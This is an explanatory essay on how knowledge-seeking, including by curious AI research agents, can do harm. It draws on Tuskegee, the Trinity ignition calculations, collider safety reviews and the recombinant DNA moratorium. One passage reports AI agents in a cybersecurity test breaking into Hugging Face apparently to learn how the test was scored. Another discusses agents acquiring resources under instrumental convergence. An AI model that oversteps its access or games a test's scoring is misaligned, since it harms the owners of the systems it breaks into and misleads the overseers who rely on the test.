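# Hazardous knowledge seeking by curious AI systems

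## How the search for knowledge can do harm

Hazardous knowledge seeking is the pursuit of information in ways that do serious harm, whether or not anyone intends the harm. Human scientists have a long record of it. Researchers in AI safety, who study how artificial intelligence could cause damage and how to prevent it, ask whether a machine designed to seek knowledge would run experiments that no one should run. Such a machine has a knowledge objective, meaning that its success is measured by how much it learns, regardless of how anyone later uses the knowledge. Although this objective does not include hurting anyone, it gives the machine no reason to stop when someone is about to get hurt.

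Autonomous research agents, AI systems that plan and carry out investigations with little human direction (often called "AI scientists"), have made this question practical. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes agents that generate ideas, write and run code and report the results, and robotic laboratories that choose and carry out their own physical experiments. People may only need to set the objective, prompt the system and supervise it (*Quo Vadis?*, Jedlička, 2026). Supervision is hard to do well from outside. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 such systems and found that only 38% came with the records an outsider would need to reproduce a run.

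### Four routes to harm

An experiment can do harm while it is being run. Before Trinity, the first nuclear test, physicists had to work out whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. A study can also harm its human or animal subjects. A result can be dangerous to have even if it was safe to obtain, which was the worry in 2011 when two laboratories made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets. Getting the means to learn something, such as access to computers or money for equipment, can do harm before there is any result. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently in large part to learn how the test was scored.

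An AI system can do harm by gaining access and resources, whatever subject it is researching. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) applies the instrumental convergence argument to AI scientists. According to this argument, staying in operation and acquiring resources are rational steps towards a system's main objective, whatever that objective is. Even an agent that studies prime numbers learns faster with more computers, which may belong to someone else. The argument is about what would be rational for an agent and doesn't show how often real systems behave that way. The paper proposes confining research agents to closed computing environments, where they can't access the web or obtain more computing power for themselves.

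Harm to research subjects is the oldest of these problems and the one governments have regulated most fully. One study strongly influenced the rules in the United States.

### The Tuskegee syphilis study

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following 600 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama, to record how untreated syphilis progresses. Of these men, 399 had syphilis and 201 did not. None gave informed consent. According to the CDC's *The Syphilis Study at Tuskegee Timeline*, researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood", a local name for several ailments, and offered them free medical examinations, meals and burial insurance for taking part.

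According to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Tuskegee Syphilis Study*, the Service had been surveying and treating syphilis in poor rural counties. When the Depression cut off its funds, officials saw a chance for what they called a "study in nature", because they assumed that poor Black men would naturally go without treatment. The study addressed a real medical question, which was why some patients in the later stages did well with little or no treatment. Specialists thought the answer might show that treatment at certain stages was unnecessary. The best data would come from autopsies, so the Service offered families $50 for permission to perform one.

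The planners of the Tuskegee syphilis study expected it to take six months, but it ran for 40 years. When it began, syphilis was treated with heavy metals, which White (2020), in *Why Human Subjects Research Protection Is Important*, describes as toxic and slow, with a cure rate of about 30%. By 1943 penicillin was the treatment of choice, but the U.S. Public Health Service tried to keep the men from getting it. The Service also kept them out of the wartime draft, because the army would have diagnosed and treated them. According to White, the Service's reason for continuing was that the data were too important to abandon. It made similar decisions in later years, the last at a review in 1969.

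The Tuskegee syphilis study was not secret. Researchers published 13 reports in medical journals showing that untreated syphilis was shortening the men's lives. Peter Buxtun, who tracked cases of venereal disease in San Francisco, heard of the study in 1966 and spent years complaining through official channels. He finally gave the material to Jean Heller, an Associated Press reporter, whose story appeared on July 25, 1972. A government panel then called the study "ethically unjustified" and judged its results "disproportionately meager compared with known risks". The government announced the end of the study that November. A lawsuit on behalf of the men and their families led to a $10 million settlement in 1974, but prosecutors never charged anyone.

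Curiosity explains only part of this. False beliefs about biological differences between Black and white patients shaped the research, and it is hard to imagine the Service treating wealthier white men in the same way. But over several decades, officials repeatedly weighed the value of more data against the lives of the men who provided it and chose the data, which they could do without wishing the men any harm.

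In response, the health department issued comprehensive regulations on research with human subjects in May 1974, and Congress passed the National Research Act that July. The act created a commission whose Belmont Report, a few years later, named respect for persons, beneficence and justice as the principles for such research. Researchers funded by the department now had to obtain voluntary consent, and, as the CDC explains in *Effects on Research*, an institutional review board had to decide whether each study met ethical standards. These boards are the standard example of prior review, in which someone other than the researcher examines a proposed experiment before it may begin.

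The idea of prior review predates the Tuskegee scandal. *Implementation of Common Rule Changes to the Informed Consent Form* notes that in 1966, the year Buxtun began to complain, the US Surgeon General stressed the need for independent review before research could begin. The Tuskegee study continued for six more years and passed a review during that time. The value of review therefore depends heavily on who the reviewers are and whether they are free to say no. Institutional review boards also cover only research on human subjects, and an experiment on a virus or a computer network may have none even if it puts many people at risk.

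### Information hazards

Research can do harm even when every step in the laboratory goes to plan, because the result itself can be dangerous. This kind of danger is usually called an information hazard, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Even an unpublished finding on a server carries some risk, because it could leak.

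Several of Bostrom's categories apply to research. A data hazard is specific information that could be used to do harm, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard is a general idea that is dangerous even without the details, because knowing that something can be done may be enough to set a capable group to work on it. An attention hazard can arise even from public facts, because prominent discussion of the most potent methods shortens the search for someone who wants to do damage. Withholding the technical details of an experiment therefore removes only part of the risk. An AI system that kept its methods confidential but announced that the experiment had worked would still have released an idea hazard. Clumsy secrecy also adds risk, because adversaries can infer from an attempt to hide an idea that the idea is worth having.

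Bostrom also describes harm from the progress of a whole field. Many physicists had taken up their profession "for the sheer joy of discovery", and after Hiroshima and Nagasaki they found themselves complicit in perhaps 200,000 deaths. He notes that many of those who built the bomb feared that Hitler would get it first, and that President Truman made the decision to use it. But the bomb also depended on earlier basic research in quantum and particle physics. Bostrom thinks those earlier physicists could perhaps be excused for assuming that nothing very bad could come of their work, but that anyone who knows what followed has much less excuse.

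In the essay, Bostrom catalogues these harms but declines to estimate how common or serious they are compared with the benefits of knowledge, which is the hard part. Almost any useful finding could help somebody do something bad, so a rule against producing information hazards would forbid most of science unless it included a way to weigh harms against benefits.

### Curiosity and the value of information

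An ordinary agent does that weighing in terms of its own goals. It engages in instrumental knowledge seeking, which means it looks for information only to help it achieve something else. The value of such information is simple to calculate.

Suppose an agent must choose between two options. Option A pays 5 for certain. Option B pays either 10 or 0, with equal chance, so its expected payoff is also 5. An agent that chooses blind can expect 5 whichever it picks. Now let the agent find out what B will pay before it chooses. Half the time the answer is 10, and the agent takes B. The other half the answer is 0, and it takes A and collects 5. The expected payoff becomes

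0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

The information raises the expected payoff from 5 to 7.5, so it is worth at most 2.5. If running the test reduces the payoff by 3, the agent should skip it. If A's payoff were 12 instead of 5, the agent would choose A regardless of what it learned about B, so the test would be worth nothing.

Curiosity, by contrast, means valuing knowledge for its own sake, which in an AI system amounts to having a knowledge objective. One common way to score such an objective is by information gain, the amount by which an observation is expected to change the agent's beliefs, measured in bits. Learning the outcome of an even gamble yields exactly one bit whether A pays 5 or 12, even though the answer is useless when A pays 12. The ceiling of 2.5 no longer applies, because it came from the payoffs, and they don't affect information gain. How much a curious agent will give up for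 that bit depends on how its designers weighted knowledge against everything else. If they gave everything else no weight, the agent would give up anything for it.

This does not make instrumental knowledge seeking safe. The ceiling rises with the stakes, so if every payoff is multiplied by a million, the same test is worth 2.5 million. The calculation also counts only the harms that matter to the agent's goal, so it may leave out an injury to a bystander. But an instrumental agent does have a reason to stop when no further answer could change what it does. When the Tuskegee syphilis study began in 1932, it mattered to doctors whether late syphilis needed treatment, because the treatment was long and poisonous. Once penicillin had arrived, few doctors would have withheld it from new patients whatever the study found (though it might not have helped the men already in the last stages). Someone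 who wanted the data only to treat syphilis better would then have had little reason to keep collecting them.

*Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that a very capable AI is more likely to seek knowledge as a means to other goals than for its own sake. It argues that an AI would not need curiosity to make discoveries whose value no one could have estimated, such as buried treasure found by poking at an odd patch of dirt for no reason. The AI could notice from past cases that investigating oddities is sometimes useful, and set aside some effort for it, without valuing the discovery itself. On this view, even a system that began with a curiosity drive might well replace it with this more efficient calculation.

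The reply seems right within its limits, but it is less reassuring than it might appear. An agent that investigates oddities in case they prove useful later will run many experiments with no foreseeable use, so from the outside it will look much like a curious agent. The essay also allows that language models may come to value some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans did. And its argument concerns what a superintelligence would settle on if left to itself, whereas designers have been deliberately giving systems knowledge objectives for decades.

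*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) traces how designs for curious AI agents have developed. Early designs rewarded an agent for encountering things it had failed to predict. This led to the "noisy TV problem", in which an agent may watch random static indefinitely because static can never be predicted. Later designs rewarded the agent for how quickly its predictions improved, so static earned no reward because it contains nothing to learn. In the paper's example of a curious agent studying a new material, the agent keeps several competing hypotheses, predicts what each candidate experiment would show under each of them, runs the experiment it expects to learn most from, updates the hypotheses and begins again. That loop has no step for assessing what the experiment would do to the laboratory or the people in it. Curiosity does not provide that check, so a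 designer has to add it separately. *Computational Curiosity (A Book Draft)* (2015) had already called for curious machines to operate under risk management and within ethical boundaries.

Most current agents are not curious in this sense. Amayuelas and colleagues argue that agents built on large language models explore by drawing varied samples from a fixed model, rather than by choosing actions for what they would learn from them. They name three experimental systems that do choose actions this way, though people still set the field of inquiry for each. They also suggest testing for curiosity by offering an agent actions of similar value for its task, seeing whether it prefers the more informative one, and checking that the preference disappears when the reward for learning is switched off.

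Some behavioural evidence supports this. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) studied what agents do when they come across a ready-made solution to their task. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks performed by typing commands to a computer, agents found the solution in 79–81% of runs but used it in only 37–50%. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but used the command in fewer than 7%. Engländer interprets this as a lack of curiosity about the environment, which may be part of the explanation. But the agents might also have learned in training not to cheat, in which case the figures are weaker evidence about curiosity than they seem.

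### Misuse and unprompted hazard

Much of the work on dangerous research by AI systems concerns people with bad intentions. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark that simulates scientific misuse across 12 disciplines, found that harmfulness scores rose by more than 32% in agentic systems with deep research capabilities. This is a serious result about what a malicious user could obtain, but it does not show what such a system would do for a user who wanted nothing harmful.

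*Risks of AI scientists* (Tang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes malicious intent, which includes users splitting a dangerous project into innocent-looking pieces, from unintended consequences, where dangerous steps arise during a benign task. Many of its examples of unintended consequences are mistakes, such as wrong reaction settings that cause an explosion, and better systems would probably make fewer of them. But an agent with a knowledge objective might choose a dangerous experiment because it would learn the most from it, and then carry it out correctly. Greater skill would only make the agent better at finding such experiments. *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values* (Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald, 2026) lists harmful and immoral research first among nine ethical issues that more autonomous AI raises for science.

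The usual defences against misuse do little to prevent an AI system from making a hazardous choice that no one asked for. A filter that refuses malicious requests would not block a request to find out why a treatment fails. The danger arises later, when the system decides how to find out, and King warns that AI scientists could connect scientific reasoning "directly to dangerous physical actions". Unprompted hazards and misuse can still overlap, because a system might produce a dangerous result that nobody requested, and a person might then find it and use it.

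## The first nuclear test and the particle colliders

A few times, physicists have had to calculate whether an experiment could destroy the world, because they couldn't safely find out by running it. The first was the Trinity test in July 1945. The physicists there wanted a weapon before Germany had one, so this was instrumental knowledge seeking under wartime pressure. The particle colliders of half a century later are closer to curiosity-driven research, since their main purpose is to find out what matter is made of.

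### Could a nuclear explosion ignite the air?

In the summer of 1942, at a small meeting of theoretical physicists in Berkeley, Edward Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air around it. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy made the neighbouring air fuse too, the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon run the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train to Michigan to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, about this possibility.

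Hans Bethe, later the head of the theory division at Los Alamos, made the first estimate. In a 1991 interview with Horgan, included in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, he recalled finding the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and said that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Teller later gave the problem to Emil Konopinski, who made much more thorough calculations. But Wiescher and Langanke (2024) point out in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* that nobody had experimental data on how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not use experiments to rule out ignition before the test.

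Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the full argument in 1946, a year after Trinity, in a secret report that the government declassified in the 1970s. A fire of this kind can spread only if fusion heats the air faster than the air loses heat. Fusion energy goes first to the nuclei, which pass some of it to the electrons. The hot electrons radiate it away as X-rays, which escape because air is transparent to them. The three physicists compared the rates of heating and heat loss over a range of temperatures. Where they lacked data, they made assumptions that favored a fire, for instance that nitrogen nuclei react about as often as their size would allow. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, although the margin, which they called the "safety factor", shrank as the air got hotter.

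The report left open a "distant probability" that burning might spread in some more complicated way, and it called for further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. That support came in the early 1950s, when physicists at Oak Ridge National Laboratory used a new accelerator to measure the fusion rates. They found that nitrogen fused less readily than the report had assumed. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told the experimenters directly why the measurements were wanted.

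So the original answer was right, but the decision to go ahead came before the data. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, Compton and Oppenheimer decided to continue with the bomb while they tried to quantify the risk, because they feared a German one. Accounts differ on how much risk Compton would have accepted. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that he had set a limit of three chances in a million of global catastrophe, and that the calculated risk came out slightly lower. (Horgan gives the figure from the same interview as one in three million.) Bethe said that Buck had misunderstood, and that ignition was "not a matter of probabilities" because it was impossible. Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place, since many of the quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. But although the story made Compton look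 as if he had gambled with everyone's life, he seems never to have corrected it.

The figure of three in a million can't be derived from anything in the 1946 report, so it is probably a poor guide to the physical risk. But if Compton believed it, he was willing to take that chance for the whole world without its knowledge. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously, but notes that wartime secrecy ruled out external review and that the physicists had strong reasons to want a reassuring answer. He also doubts that one nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide when the checking was good enough.

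### Castle Bravo

Nine years later, scientists at Los Alamos got a different calculation badly wrong. They expected Castle Bravo, a thermonuclear test in the Pacific on March 1, 1954, to yield between four and eight megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains that the designers understood the relevant theory but treated lithium-7 as inert, so their model left out the material that supplied most of the energy.

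Ord and colleagues distinguish three ways a scientific argument can fail. The theory can be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The calculation can be wrong, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Or the theory and the calculation can both be correct while the model omits something that matters, as happened at Castle Bravo, where checking the calculation again would not have helped.

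Ord thinks this should lower our confidence in the earlier work on ignition. The Castle Bravo team had spent longer on their calculation and knew more about fusion, so it is hard to believe that the wartime team had less than a 1% chance of a major error. The comparison may have limits, because the two calculations differed in kind. A yield prediction is meant to be accurate and can be too high or too low, whereas Konopinski and his co-authors deliberately exaggerated the danger, so a modest error would not have overturned their result. But pessimistic assumptions about the reactions they considered would not have protected against any they had missed.

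### The collider safety reviews

A collider drives beams of particles into each other at nearly the speed of light, which concentrates a great deal of energy in a very small space. In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) when people began asking whether it could create a black hole. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the physicist Frank Wilczek tried to calm these fears but mentioned, apparently as an afterthought, that the collisions might produce "strangelets", small lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", but the press was soon asking about it.

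Particle colliders raised three fears. The first was that a black hole might swallow the Earth. The second was that the vacuum of space might not be in its lowest energy state. If so, a violent enough collision could start a bubble of a different vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. The third involved strangelets, which are lumps of strange matter, and it required more assumptions. Strange matter would have to be stable, the collider would have to make a lump of it, and the lump would have to carry a negative charge. It would then attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more strange matter until nothing else was left. Theory suggested that any strangelets would have a positive charge, which would make them harmless.

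*Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) records that Wilczek was one of four physicists the laboratory asked for a report. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (1999), Busza, Jaffe, Sandweiss and Wilczek concluded that well-established physics "firmly excluded" all three events, and they saw no reason for delay.

They also used an argument from cosmic rays, which Piet Hut and Martin Rees had first made about vacuum decay in 1983. Fast particles from space have been colliding with the Moon for billions of years, many of them at higher energies than any collider can reach. If such collisions could set off a catastrophe, they should have destroyed the Moon already.

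The comparison is not exact, because a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, so the debris flies onward at great speed and has little chance to react with anything. Two beams that meet head-on can leave slow-moving debris. Dar, De Rujula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided this problem by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Any strangelets from those collisions would slow down, end up inside newly forming stars and eventually destroy them, and astronomers would see the explosions. They used the observed rate of supernovae to calculate that the risk was below two in a billion for each year that RHIC ran. They admitted that someone could always invent an ad hoc hypothesis to escape the argument, but they judged RHIC safe "beyond reasonable doubt".

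CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, also reviewed the safety of its much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC). *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) extended the cosmic-ray argument to the Sun, white dwarfs and neutron stars, all of which survive collisions above the LHC's energy. By then, data from RHIC were also available. The particles produced there matched simple thermal models, which made strangelet production very unlikely.

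For black holes, they expected any that formed to evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation. Critics replied that this was itself an untested theory, and that some physicists had even proposed using colliders to test it. Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered in 2008 with three arguments in a row:

- Several different theories imply that such black holes decay quickly.
- If they did not decay, cosmic rays would have been making them too. The Earth could have survived those and still be in danger from the LHC's only if black holes could quickly shed their electric charge, which a stable black hole probably could not do.
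- If they were both stable and neutral, they would either take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume it, or they would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see.

Ord and colleagues approve of this design, because each argument matters only if the ones before it fail.

### Kent's criticism of the risk bounds

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent (2003), a theoretical physicist at Cambridge, asked whether the cosmic-ray bounds were low enough to be reassuring on their own, as both groups of reviewers had originally suggested. He did not claim that RHIC was dangerous.

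Over RHIC's planned ten years, the main bound from Dar and his co-authors came to two in 100 million. That sounds tiny. But the world then had about six billion people, and

0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120

A risk at the level of the bound is therefore equivalent, in expected deaths, to killing 120 people. The most cautious assumptions in the revised Brookhaven review gave a bound of about one in 100,000, or 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of the review included a weaker bound of about one in 10,000, or 600,000 expected deaths, which the reviewers described as leaving "a comfortable margin of error".

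Dar, De Rujula and Heinz made a similar mistake when they wrote that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, and at a risk of two in 100 million per run, the expected number of catastrophes is one.

After Kent complained, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring descriptions, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and stressed that they found the theoretical arguments sufficient without the bounds. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response. But he objected that, as he understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to get authorisation again.

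Alvaro De Rujula, who led CERN's panel and co-wrote the 1999 paper, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. Kent asked in response whether anyone would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. If not, it is hard to see why a gamble with the same expected death toll should be acceptable, especially since most people think one enormous disaster is at least as bad as the same number of separate deaths. He also compared the bounds with British policy on nuclear waste, which rejected any risk above one in a million per year of killing perhaps five people. The world's population is about a billion times larger than five, so a consistent policy would require a risk of extinction below about one in 10¹⁵ per year.

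Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which a man-made extinction risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk from asteroids, roughly one in a billion per year. Kent was unpersuaded. He argued that the owners of a factory that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend it by pointing out that this hardly changed the death rate. He took more seriously the objection that his argument counted the risks of an experiment but not its benefits, since physics might one day lead to discoveries that save many lives. He replied that the reviewers had called the risk negligible, which is different from claiming that it was worth taking, and that nobody had put the second claim to the public.

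I think a defender of RHIC does better to argue from theory. The Moon's survival puts an upper bound on the risk but doesn't give an estimate of it. Kent makes this point himself, and adds that if current theory is right, the risk is exactly zero. The defense then depends on how far we should trust the theory.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues turned this into a formula. When a safety report gives a probability of disaster, it is really giving the probability on the assumption that its own argument is sound. To get the probability we care about, we have to add the case in which the argument is flawed:

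P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose a report calculates a risk of one in a billion. Suppose also that there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that if it is flawed the risk is one in 10,000. Then

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.0001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0000001

or about one in 10 million. This is a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the second term.

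Beyond a certain point, lowering the calculated figure therefore barely reduces the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano, who worked on both the LHC review and the black hole paper, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black hole disaster. Using 10⁻⁴⁰ in the formula instead of one in a billion lowers the total by about 1%.

One in 1,000 seems a fair guess for the chance of a flaw. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Physics papers may be more reliable, but the supernova argument for RHIC took around 30 steps, and a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step adds up to about 0.3%.

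In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in that argument. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because even if planets were often destroyed, anyone considering the question would be living on one that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still found a risk below one in a trillion per year.

The formula's weak point is the probability of disaster if the argument is flawed, which nobody knows how to estimate. Ord and colleagues use one in 1,000 as an example, which gives a total of about one in a million, but they concede that we have very little idea what the value should be for the LHC. I suspect it is often much lower, because a mistake in a proof of safety usually leaves the experiment just as safe as before. For example, when Tegmark and Bostrom corrected the gap they had found, their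 bound was tighter than the one from 1999. But a very low value needs its own argument. If we would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and only one safety argument in 10,000 of this quality is flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw has to be below 0.15%. The safety report did not try to show that, and Ord and colleagues concluded that the report should not be the last word on the LHC's safety.

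One objection is that this argument proves too much, since we can't completely rule out that dropping a pencil will end the world. Their answer is that we know of no way it could, so the disaster seems just as likely to follow from not dropping it, and the two possibilities cancel out. With a collider, physicists had at least described a mechanism that could cause a disaster.

A second argument for safety reduces the risk of error if it is independent of the first. If two arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But the cosmic-ray bounds depend on theoretical assumptions about how strangelets form and behave, and Kent warned that the bounds may be wrong if those assumptions are wrong.

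### Assessors who wanted the experiment to run

The people who assessed the risks of Trinity were building the bomb, and those who assessed the colliders were particle physicists whose field had waited years for the machines. Their stake in the projects could have biased them, but it does not refute their arguments, which others can check, and they had as much to lose from the end of the world as anyone else. Critics can be biased too. Ord and colleagues note that a protester who expects danger is as likely to build a model that shows it as an advocate is to build one that shows safety.

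However, a flaw is more likely to survive when the people making the argument have a stake in the result. Four capable physicists wrote that a one-in-10,000 bound on destroying the Earth left a comfortable margin. They would very likely have caught a mistake of that size if it had supported cancelling the experiment. In the formula, this bias raises the probability that the argument is flawed, but it isn't reflected in the calculated risk.

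Ordinary scientific habits add to the problem. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, Kent notes that researchers routinely drop a hypothesis with a 1% chance of being right, which is sensible if a mistake would only waste a year. But even a one-in-a-million chance of error is alarming if the error could destroy the planet. Kent wanted one group to make the case for safety and another to attack it. Ord and colleagues propose a similar "red team" of devil's advocates, and Ord thinks that even the Manhattan Project could have set one up without breaking secrecy. Kent also wanted people to agree on an acceptable level of risk before anyone proposed a particular experiment, and to include experts with no stake in it.

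Such experts are hard to find, because almost everyone who understands strangelets is a physicist. But Kent was a physicist too, and CERN helped fund his critique. He could correct the RHIC reviewers because they had published their reasoning, whereas no outsider could have done the same for Trinity.

An AI system with a knowledge objective would have the same kind of stake if it assessed its own experiments, and so do AI companies when they write safety cases for their own models. The physicists also had a reason to avoid an accident because they lived on the planet at risk. A system that valued only knowledge would have a reason to avoid one only if the accident would stop it from learning.

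## Scientists' calls to halt work on recombinant DNA and mirror life

The collider physicists argued that their experiments were safe and then ran them, but biologists have twice asked one another to stop before anyone knew whether the work was dangerous. In 1974 they put off some experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different sources. The halt lasted about seven months, and the harm that people feared never came. In 2024 a group of scientists called on the world not to create mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. Nobody has made a mirror organism, so this warning has not been tested.

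### A tumour virus and a gut bacterium

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, wanted to study how genes work in mammalian cells. He planned to use SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents, to carry new genes into the cells. His student Janet Mertz described the plan at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg in alarm. Biologists did much of their work in *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Pollack feared that if the virus's genes got into *E. coli*, the bacteria might spread them to people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, reports that Pollack called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition". Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the part of the work that involved *E. coli*. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies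 and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, he could not say with certainty that he and his staff were safe.

The evidence about the virus itself was somewhat reassuring, since the available data showed no change in cancer rates among the several million people who had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40. Berg helped to organise a meeting on such hazards in January 1973, at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Francis Black of Yale suggested there that controlling cancer might be worth five or ten deaths. James Watson, a co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, replied that the dead could easily be people who had taken no part in the research and would get none of the fame.

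That summer Herbert Boyer told a conference in New Hampshire that he and Stanley Cohen had joined genes from two sources and that the method was simple. Someone called out, "Now we can combine any DNA." The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy turned to Berg.

### The Berg letter

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore and nine colleagues published their answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*. They asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment. The first might give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would put genes from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into bacteria. They also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, to set up an advisory committee, and they called for an international meeting early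 the next year. They admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that the delay would prevent some worthwhile experiments.

Most research could go on as before. In an interview with Discover, Berg recalled that the group had singled out only three experiments for caution, and described some of the others as safe enough to do in a kitchen sink. But the signatories were giving up some of their own research, because Boyer, Cohen and several others led the laboratories doing this work. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, was already running experiments of the first type and pledged to stop them.

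The National Library of Medicine calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. Time's *Doomsday* describes an earlier case of self-policing in 1939, when a few physicists asked their colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. The physicists continued their experiments, though.

The National Library of Medicine and *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) both state that scientists everywhere observed the moratorium. Nobody was inspecting laboratories, so this claim rests largely on scientists' own reports, and Berg and Maxine Singer had helped lead the effort.

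### The Asilomar conference

About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide whether to resume the halted recombinant DNA experiments. About 60 came from outside the United States, and 16 journalists attended on condition that they publish nothing until the meeting ended. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, warned the scientists that if they failed to agree, there was nobody else to turn to.

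In 1975, biologists had very little data on the dangers of recombinant DNA, and they had put on hold many of the experiments that could have measured them. The collider physicists at least had evidence from billions of years of cosmic rays. Biologists later found that species also exchange DNA in nature, which removed much of the worry about moving DNA between species.

Watson soon demanded an end to the moratorium he had helped to call, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, pressed for what he called biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. This gave the meeting a way to restart research without relying only on walls and air filters. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers explained how the courts might treat an accident and predicted that the government would want a say. Fredrickson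 thinks the lawyers' talk made the scientists more determined to settle the matter themselves.

The organisers wrote a statement overnight, and Berg called a vote on it as the lunch bell rang. Four or five people voted against it, including Watson and Cohen. Cohen protested that he couldn't support a statement without seeing the wording.

*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) recommended that containment match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of containment.

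| Level | Estimated danger | Typical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Well understood and very small | Laboratory coats, no eating or drinking |
| Low | New organisms unlikely to be more harmful than the originals | Restricted access, safety cabinets for some procedures |
| Moderate | A real chance of a harmful organism | Gloves, air pressure that keeps microbes in, weakened bacteria |
| High | Possibly severe harm to staff or the public | Airlocks, showers on leaving, filtered exhaust, rigorously tested weakened bacteria |

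The conference participants left a few experiments off the scale, including work with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, because they considered them too dangerous to do with existing methods. All other experiments could resume. The participants expected to be wrong about some of the levels, so they wanted the rules to start strict and change as evidence came in.

### The NIH guidelines

NIH (1976) applied its guidelines from June 23 of that year to its own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. Other federal agencies adopted them, and most companies complied voluntarily. The guidelines assigned each kind of experiment one of four levels of physical containment and one of three levels of biological containment. The middle biological level required bacteria of which only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. That figure does not make physical barriers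 unnecessary. A litre of dense culture can hold roughly a trillion bacteria, and if all of it escaped,

1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000,000 = 10,000

would survive. For the highest biological level, researchers also had to confirm the weakness of the bacteria by feeding them to animals.

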